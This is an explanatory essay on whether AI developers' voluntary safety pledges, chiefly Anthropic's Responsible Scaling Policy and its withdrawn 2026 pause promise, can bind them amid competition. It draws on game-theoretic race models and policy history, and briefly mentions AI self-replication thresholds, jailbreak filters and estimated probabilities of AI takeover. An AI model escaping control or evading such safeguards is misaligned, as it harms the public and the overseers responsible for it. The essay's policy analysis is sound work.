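# Whether an AI developer's own commitments can bind it while rivals compete

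## What it means for a company's own commitment to bind

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. The frameworks consist largely of self-imposed commitments, which are public promises that a company makes about its own conduct without a law requiring them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices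 into legal requirements. People disagree about whether companies can keep such promises, because a company that keeps one may lose ground to rivals that never made it.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 offers some evidence for both sides. In February it withdrew its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, without ever having paused under that promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". In November, when the promise no longer applied, the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions), according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls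 for AI guardrails in new essay*. Neither event settles much about whether a company's own commitments can bind it without a clear account of what binding would look like.

### When a promise changes conduct

A commitment binds a company if it makes the company act against its commercial interest in a way it otherwise would not have. Keeping an easy promise doesn't show that the promise was binding. For example, a developer that promises to check a product for bugs before selling it would probably have checked anyway. A promise to hold back a finished model for months is a better test because the delay puts revenue, and perhaps the company's lead, at risk.

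It is harder to establish what a company would have done without its promise than to establish the cost, because nobody can observe that alternative. Three quite different histories can leave the same public record, in which a company promised to be careful and nobody has yet found it careless.

Anthropic's promise to pause may have changed its conduct. The best candidate for such a change is a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which includes filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and controls against theft of the model. Under its old Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had to have the required protections ready before its models reached the next capability level, or pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) counts this kind of "forcing function" among the policy's past successes, though the evidence comes from Anthropic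 itself. If that is right, a promise to pause can bind a company without any pause, because the company does the safety work early to avoid stopping.

A company may also keep a commitment only because it would have acted the same way without one. For example, a developer has commercial reasons to protect its model from theft even if it never promised to. In a comment on a forum post about the November delay, a user called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of initial training and was moving its computers to the later stages, as it would in any normal cycle. The public announcement doesn't rule this out.

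The last possibility is that the promise was never tested. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses for safety while others press on, has not yet arisen. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that the company would ever pause. They also report that Anthropic itself saw a defect in the old arrangement. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. When a company decides for itself whether the condition for its promise has been met, the promise can go untested for a long time.

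In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call an authority to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They ask companies either to exercise it under independent observation or to admit that they have not. They would most like to see the number of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. That number comes closer to the definition of binding than a count of stops does, because a company can stop for reasons unrelated to its promises.

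### Schelling on credible commitment

The theory behind binding commitments comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that the power to constrain someone else can depend on the power to bind oneself. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces much of later game theory to the book and notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the field's founders, credited Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make firm commitments.

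His simplest example is a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer can announce that he will go no higher, but the seller knows that he would still gain by paying $17,000. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so his announcement has become true and the seller has reason to believe it. A forfeit of $1,000 would not have worked, because he could pay $17,000, lose the bet and still come out $2,000 ahead.

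Outsiders can believe a promise, then, when breaking it would cost the promiser more than keeping it. Write *C* for the cost of keeping the promise, *L* for the loss that follows if others learn that the company broke it, and *p* for the probability that they do learn. A company that weighs only its own interest keeps its word when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Several of Schelling's observations bear on how large the left-hand side can be. He argued that pledging one's reputation works only if both the original position and the eventual outcome become public. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches newsletter piece, objects to the November delay on this ground, saying that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. Schelling also observed that threats lose credibility when the other side can see how the threatener might talk his way out, and the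 same applies to promises. The old RSP had a visible way out, a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones.

Whether a commitment binds also depends on who can cancel it. In the house example, the seller could end the buyer's commitment by paying the third party to release him from his bet. A company that writes its own policy can change it without anyone's consent. Anthropic issued nine versions of the RSP between September 2023 and July 2026. It had good reasons to revise the policy, because the technology changes so fast, and Williams and Freund approve of its doing so, but the same freedom to revise as it learns also lets it back away from its commitments.

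Schelling also explains why anyone would want to give that freedom up. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. Schelling describes this right as the power to make a promise. Anthropic describes its RSP as a voluntary framework, which does not by itself give the public a contract to sue on, so something else has to back the promise.

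### Who could make a broken promise expensive

Customers can buy from another developer, and recruits can take another job. Staff can leave, object internally or tell outsiders what they have seen. Jacob Young, another commenter on the November delay, was counting on staff to speak out when he predicted that someone would blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. Investors can sell their shares or refuse to put in new money, and business partners can attach conditions to what they supply. Rivals can respond to a broken promise by dropping their own restraint. The state can impose fines or bans, or give its contracts to other companies.

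Some of these groups can also punish a company for keeping its word. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that investors in frontier AI are betting on speed and will not let the companies slow down. An investor may dislike both broken promises, which raises *L*, and delay, which raises *C*.

### Kinds of commitment

Commitments differ in what triggers them. A *unilateral pledge*, such as Anthropic's current commitment to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, applies whatever rivals do. But Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's policy doesn't make clear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet its unilateral commitments.

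An *if-then commitment on capability* takes effect only when a model has a specified dangerous capability. The withdrawn pause promise was of this type. Under it, the developer would stop training if capabilities advanced beyond what its safety measures could handle, and would not resume until the required measures were in place.

A *conditional pledge* can instead depend on what rivals do. An appendix to the current RSP commits Anthropic to following its own recommendations for the whole industry, but only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The old policy also had a condition that depended on rivals, but it worked in the opposite direction. Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could loosen them if competitors lagged, at first only in an "extreme emergency" and, from the second version, in a wider range of cases. Now, Williams and Freund explain,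 it starts from a lower level and adopts the stricter safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, which is common among companies that keep their research secret, Anthropic therefore stays at the lower level, whereas the old policy would have kept the strict safeguards in place.

In a *mutual conditional pledge*, two or more rivals make matching promises, and each promise depends on the others' compliance. Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to cheat, and fear of this may prevent the deal. His remedy is to split the sum into small instalments, so that neither side risks more than one instalment on the other's good faith. Anthropic and OpenAI came close to such a pledge in September 2026. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators,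 outside experts with access close to an employee's, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. But Anthropic's promise was unconditional, and neither company had said that it would stop if the other did.

*Procedural commitments* concern what a company publishes and who checks it. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and giving its reasons for going ahead. Outsiders can easily see whether a report has appeared, so *p* is high, and publishing one is a much smaller burden than halting training. But a company can keep such a promise fully and still build whatever it likes. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but note that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

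### The positions

Some people hold that only law can make a company slow down against its interest. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind came close to this view in early 2026. According to Semafor, both suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation, because a company can slow itself but not its rivals. Tech Trenches reaches a similar conclusion out of distrust of self-regulation, and argues that a rule a company writes, interprets and enforces on itself is only a request.

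Others think agreement among developers could make commitments binding, at least for a while. Anthropic's commitments that depend on competitors rest on this view, and the company suggests that independent bodies might enforce standards through voluntary mechanisms before governments do. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a sequence in which a company first publishes who can stop a project, then signs a contract giving an outsider the power to stop it, and law finally secures the arrangement. They cite banking supervision, which began as an agreement among the supervised banks before statute made it compulsory.

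The remaining position is that private pressure already binds in part. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices attract talent and competitors copy them to keep up. Amodei says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that after a few such messages those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. His story shows how the mechanism is supposed to work, but he heads the firm that benefits.

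One person can hold both views. In the same essay, Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and asks for legislation to pace the frontier, that is, to slow development so that safety work can keep up. People disagree about how much they can rely on each force once restraint becomes expensive.

### How close the companies are

How much a developer loses by keeping a commitment depends on how close its rivals are. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says US frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of a leader's margin over the next American company, and between 12 and 23 per cent of its margin over Chinese developers. These are one executive's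 round numbers, offered to show how much his own company was giving up, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

A week of delay may also mean losing more progress than it used to. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by the nonprofit METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work in late 2026 bring about as much progress as twelve weeks did in late 2025.

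The type of delay also matters. A company that withholds a finished model from the public loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. If the company postpones training instead, it loses some of that head start on the next model.

A company that delays loses ground only to companies that keep moving. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, observed that safety problems had also forced OpenAI to slow down that autumn, by around the same amount. If two leaders pause for the same six weeks, neither gains on the other, though both lose ground to everyone behind them.

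## Why competition works against a pledge made by one company

A company that slows down alone suffers all the losses from its delay, while its rivals share in the added safety and may pick up the business it loses. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) first stated this problem formally, in a model of teams that can win a race by skimping on precautions.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

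In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

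Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its project is now riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Safety falls as teams join, because a team that will probably lose has less to fear from its own carelessness. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

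Knowing more about rivals can increase the risk of disaster. Take two teams with *e* = 1 again, but let capability count for twice as much (µ = 2). Under the formulas, the risk is then zero if the teams know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know both. A team that knows it is barely ahead has to cut precautions, or the team behind could overtake it by cutting its own.

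Neither result holds in every case. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams take big risks and they rarely beat many rivals. The effect of information also depends on how much a small lead is worth, and in this model even the smallest lead wins outright. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* later modeled races between states, which compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close.

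Armstrong and colleagues did not include a pledge in their model, but their assumptions are enough to calculate the effect of one. Take the two ignorant teams with µ and *e* equal to 1, who each choose a safety level of 0.5 and expect a payoff of 0.25. Suppose one team promises complete safety and the other believes it. The second team then needs to sacrifice less safety to compete, and its best reply is a safety level of about 0.82. The chance of disaster drops from 50% to 12%. The team that made the promise wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff rises to 0.33 because its wins no longer end in disaster.

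The promise therefore raises the first team's payoff if the rival believes it. But once the rival has relaxed, the first team could raise its payoff further, to about 0.43, by secretly lowering its safety to 0.70. A rival that foresees this will not relax, which is Schelling's problem of credible commitment again. The promise also benefits the rival more than the first team, raising the rival's payoff to 0.54, so each team would prefer the other to promise first.

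### What one more month of delay costs a company

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how AI companies choose their speed. Each company divides its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, capability research and safety research, with safety research fixed at 5%. It chooses the share for capability research once and keeps it throughout a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

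Compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so a slower company has more compute when it reaches each later stage. Restraint therefore delays a company less than it otherwise would. A company that halves its research share from 50% to 25% finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18.

In the model, Gan measures the danger of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI as a monthly hazard rate that adds up over the period. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − exp(−*H*), so a cumulative hazard of about 1.39 means a 75% probability. Some of the hazard comes from using a powerful AI model, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both.

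A company that goes slower therefore knows more by the time it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to danger at that level. In Gan's baseline, the first effect is larger. He defines the value of a month, *V*, as the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If the companies learned nothing from safety research, *V* would be negative and delay would only make catastrophe more likely.

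A catastrophe at any company wipes out the value of all of them. If no catastrophe occurs, every company keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Arriving early makes a company more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds of beating a given rival by exp(κ), where κ measures how sensitive the contest is to timing. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

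Suppose that *N* identical companies are racing and one of them considers arriving a month later. Each effect below is a fraction of that company's expected payoff.

- It gains *V*/*N* from the lower hazard, because its own models account for only one *N*th of the industry's hazard.
- It loses *r*, the monthly discount rate, because its payoff arrives a month later.
- It loses κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* because its odds of winning the prize get worse. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + *NB*).

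The company accepts the delay if the gain is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying through by *N* gives the condition

*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. He assumes three companies, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize that makes up half the industry's value (π = 0.5). The hurdle is then about 8.3% a month: 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% because each company counts only a third of the hazard it adds, and 7.5% for the contest.

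A common rule that slows all the companies equally has to meet a much lower threshold. It doesn't change any company's odds of winning, and the companies together count the whole fall in hazard, so the condition is *V* ≥ *r*, or 0.25% a month. A month of delay that cut the cumulative hazard by 0.05 (5% in these units) would be well worth it for the three companies together, but none would delay alone.

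| Scenario | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

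These results come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan does not offer them as forecasts. In the racing row, both the 18 months and the 75% are inputs he assumed. The common rule is the single research share that maximises the companies' joint payoff, with no weight on anyone else's losses. Even purely selfish companies would together choose to take nearly six years if each could be sure the others would do the same.

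The last two rows match Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more competitors make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In that model, once there are more than a certain number of companies, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In Gan's table, however, the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays the same as companies join. If each newcomer adds hazard of its own, companies may do less research as their number grows, although total risk still rose in every case he calculated.

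### Why a promise to go slowly would not hold

Suppose all three companies promise to keep to the common rule's pace. At that pace, one more month of delay cuts the cumulative hazard by only 0.25%, far below the 8.3% a company needs to accept the delay. Each company would therefore gain by speeding up again, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

His payoff formula shows roughly how strong the temptation to break the promise is. In units of *B*, each company expects about 0.48 if all three race and 1.6 if all three keep the promise. If one returns to 50% research while the others stay slow, it expects about 2.2 and the other two expect 0.54. All three would rather everyone kept the promise than everyone raced, but each does best by breaking it while the others keep it.

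The companies in this model choose their speed once, so none can respond to a broken promise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that companies can keep to a mutual limit on speed without outside enforcement when they earn profits during the race and can react to each other.

Gan also calculates what happens when one company restrains itself and the other two respond as suits them best.

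| Restrained company's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability, one company restrained | Catastrophe probability, all restrained | Part of the common rule's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Gan stresses how far this falls short of a common rule, though the restrained company is only one of three and achieves nearly a third of the gain. An 18-point fall in the probability of catastrophe would also be a large benefit to everyone else. But by the same payoff formula, a company that slows to 0.06% alone reduces its own expected payoff by about a fifth, from 0.48 to 0.38, while each rival's roughly doubles to 1.0.

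In this model, a company loses far less from mild restraint than from deep and lasting restraint. If one company halves its research share to 25% while its rivals stay at 50%, it arrives four months later and loses less than 1% of its expected payoff. The loss is small because racing companies have already sped up so much that arriving a month earlier or later makes almost no difference to them. Competition therefore doesn't rule out a delay of six weeks. But the first few months of delay achieve little, lowering the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to about 72%.

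### How rivals respond

A pledge would do more good if rivals responded by slowing down, and less if they sped up. Either can happen in Gan's model. When one company slows, each rival becomes more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But with three or more companies, each rival also has a reason to speed up, because its chance of winning moves closer to one half, where a month's head start makes the most difference.

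For small changes from an equal race, rivals slow down if

Π/*B* > *N*(*N* − 2)

and speed up if Π/*B* is smaller. With two companies the right-hand side is zero, so the rival always slows. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times the business that every company keeps, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's baseline has three companies and a ratio of exactly three, so small acts of restraint produce no response at all. The larger ones in the table do make rivals slow, though only part of the way. A unilateral pledge is therefore more likely to backfire in a crowded field.

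### More safety work without a limit on speed

Many pledges promise better safeguards rather than a slower pace. Gan tests a version of this by raising the share of compute that every company spends on safety from 5% to 25%. If the companies can still choose their speed, they raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, leaving none for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability falls to 4.1%.

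Similarly, companies race faster when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of safety research yields a quarter more knowledge, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63% at an unchanged speed. But the companies respond by raising capability research to 61%, and the probability ends up at 66%. Across the improvements that Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. He applies this reasoning to the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, safety pledges reduce risk, but by less than they would if companies didn't speed up in response.

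### What the numbers rest on

Gan took several of his inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group assumed that there were three frontier companies, that takeoff at full speed would last 18 months, and that the chance of AI takeover was 75%, which regulation could reduce to about 40%. It offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe.

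Gan also assumed that racing companies would put half their compute into capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. Discounting and the shared hazard contribute only 0.75% to the hurdle, so the contest has to contribute the remaining 7.5% for companies to race as fast as he assumed. The model therefore shows how strongly the market would have to reward an early arrival to make companies race this hard, but it can't show that real companies do so.

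Gan's results depend heavily on the assumed level of danger. When he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the hurdle falls from 8.3% to 1.7% a month, and a common rule reduces the risk from 25% to 3.8%. If the starting chance is below about 11.8%, the companies would put more than half their compute into research even with no prize for speed, because the danger is too small to outweigh the benefit of arriving sooner. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, though his model assumes a full-speed takeoff and the surveys don't. Someone who accepts estimates this low has less reason to blame the prize for the race, but no more reason to expect a company to slow down alone.

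The share of the added risk attributed to competition also depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan first removes the link between speed and the prize, he closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each company count all of the hazard its own research adds, removing the competition afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%, or 44% when he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

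Either change on its own would slow the race considerably. The probability of catastrophe is 12% without the contest, and 33% if each company counts all of its own hazard. Anything that makes being first less valuable, or makes a company answer for the danger it creates, could therefore help a pledge. Gan identifies one arrangement that would do both. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would choose the common rule's pace. He notes that real releases come late, leave out private research, and reach foreign rivals.

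### What could rescue a unilateral pledge

The payoff in Gan's model consists of the prize and the surviving business at the end of the race. It leaves out current revenue, reputation, staff and the law. Whether these factors could hold a company to its promise depends on what it would gain by breaking it, which is the *C* in the earlier condition that *p* × *L* must exceed *C*. At the common rule's pace, arriving one month sooner raises a company's expected payoff by about 2.7%. For a company worth $500 billion, that is roughly $13 billion for the first month gained. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the gain is closer to 0.5%, or $2.5 billion. To hold a company to a deep slowdown, the omitted factors would have to threaten losses about that large, and larger still if the breach might go unnoticed.

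Revenue from current customers could make slowing down either less costly or more costly. A company that cuts research has more compute left to serve customers, though in Gan's model it earns nothing from serving them. If it did, slowing down would cost it less. But customers may leave for a rival's better AI, and then falling behind would reduce revenue as well as the chance of winning the prize.

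Reputation could support a pledge more strongly if customers cared about a developer's conduct as well as who was first, because a head start would then count for less. Gan finds that halving κ, which measures how much a head start counts, cuts the racing companies' research share from 50% to 8%, stretches the takeoff to 29.4 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. That result requires the whole market to change. For reputation to help bind one company acting alone, the company would have to be rewarded for keeping its promise or lose business for breaking it.

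How much a company gains from breaking its pledge and speeding up depends partly on its staff. If researchers left in response, the company would have fewer people to do the faster work, and some of those who left might join a rival. But researchers who want to work on the most capable models might also leave if the company kept its pledge and fell behind.

The companies in the model also ignore every loss beyond their own value. A company whose leaders cared about the other victims of a catastrophe would slow down further without outside pressure. But to keep to the common rule's pace voluntarily, it would have to give the hazard about 33 times the weight it would from commercial interest alone. A strong sense of mission might therefore lead to some restraint, but not the full slowdown.

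The law could make companies pay for the danger they create or punish them for breaking a promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models the second possibility. Before a race begins, developers can agree to act safely, but the agreement stands only if all of them accept it. The partner who kept to it, or an outside institution, then punishes anyone who breaks it. According to a later review, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), these agreements produced high levels of the most beneficial behaviour across all the conditions modelled. Developers who never sign can still take risks without punishment, so the result depends on enough developers being willing to agree in advance to a penalty for breaking their promise.

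## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to its removal in 2026

Anthropic attached no penalty to its promise to pause, and no rival had to accept the same terms. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described the promise as perhaps the most notable aspect of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. The promise lasted 29 months. It is the main test case for self-imposed commitments because Anthropic published the text at each stage, and several of its employees have since argued in public about what the promise meant and why Anthropic had to remove it.

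### What version 1.0 promised

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely copying the US government's levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 (ASL-3) if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had to have strong security against theft before it trained such a model, and further protections against misuse before anyone used it.

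Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The company would test for the next level's capabilities every three months and each time a model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It aimed to make the tests cautious enough to trigger when a model had about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

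If a test triggered before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the company had defined the next level and put its security measures in place. If a model had already passed the level, staff would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might start to matter within a year or two.

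This first version already contained a narrow exception for reckless rivals. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions, only in consultation with governments, if a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have qualified. Anthropic also stated in a footnote that it would not treat the danger from other companies' language models as part of the background when judging how much danger its own models added, so it could not use those models to excuse its own.

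Anthropic could escape the promise more easily by amending the policy. The board of directors could change it only after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who could elect some of the directors, but the policy gave the Trust no veto. Anthropic said it expected most changes to be small, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test.

### The amendments of 2024 and 2025

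Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the promise but changed many of the rules around it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reasons. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from a dangerous capability, because these tests could miss new risks or trigger too early. It tested every six months instead of every three, because the faster schedule had left too little time for better testing. It also dropped the sixfold margin, which it thought the science could not yet support. A model that reached the original threshold for autonomy would now prompt more testing instead of stricter safeguards.

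These technical reasons are plausible, but the changes also made the promise harder to enforce, because Anthropic's own judgments replaced tripwires that an outsider could in principle have checked.

The same version widened the exception for rivals, which had covered extreme emergencies, to apply whenever another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic promised to press the US government for action if it lowered its own safeguards in response.

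Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But Anthropic withdrew a 2023 promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. It explained that capabilities did not arrive in neat groups, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes.

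Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic no longer had to protect against any sophisticated insiders, or against anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that someone seeking help with a weapon was more likely to trick a publicly available model than to steal one, and that few employees were capable of theft. This may well be right, but the company relaxed the standard in the same month it first had to meet it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI developers, complains more generally that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

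### What the policy made Anthropic do

Later that May, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4. The model was the first to need them, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical forum post published the day the news broke.

Holden Karnofsky has given the most detailed account of what the policy changed. He helped devise the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on version 3.0. He believes that without something very like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Researchers prioritized the filters largely because the policy required them. The rest of the work fell to departments with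 other things to do. Engineers had to build the filters into the products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and the companies that resell Claude had to run the same filters. Karnofsky says the written standard gave everyone a common goal, which the official responsible for the policy could pursue across departments.

These protections were also costly. In autumn 2026, Amodei named "crazy aggressive" filtering of biology requests among the decisions that showed Anthropic's seriousness. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost. The filters therefore come close to meeting the definition of a binding commitment, since they were costly and a well-placed witness says the company would not otherwise have got the same result.

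Anthropic also activated the protections without proof that it needed them, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model was dangerous, so its decision to act despite this uncertainty counts in the policy's favour.

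The effects on security were more mixed. Karnofsky credits the policy with a larger security effort and with limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's network, which make it harder to steal a model. But staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. A looser reading was achievable but not very ambitious, while a stricter one was out of reach.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and wants to show that such policies are useful, but he was arguing for removing the pause promise when he wrote this, so he had little reason to exaggerate what the old policy had achieved. It is unclear from his account whether the threat of a pause was responsible for those achievements. He says the policy worked through embarrassment, because a company that has publicly linked a standard to safety will try hard not to fall short of it. If so, a public goal with no pause attached might have worked just as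 well.

### What replaced the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ most for the most dangerous models. For a model that could help an expert team create a weapon far deadlier than Covid-19, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the weights against well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean the fourth of five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic itself promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats. The old promise to delay remains only in an appendix, in clauses that depend on where competitors stand.

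Anthropic now lists its goals for improving its safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals and "not hard commitments". It says it will grade its own progress openly and try not to weaken a goal simply because it is falling short.

Anthropic has since reported meeting at least one of its goals, which was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was January 2027, and the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* page gives the completion date as October 2026. This supports Karnofsky's view that a public goal can drive safety work without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic chose the goal, already had a technical plan for reaching it and judged the result. It would have been a harder test if meeting the goal had meant delaying a valuable model.

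Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve them. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report too. Anthropic must then also describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation.

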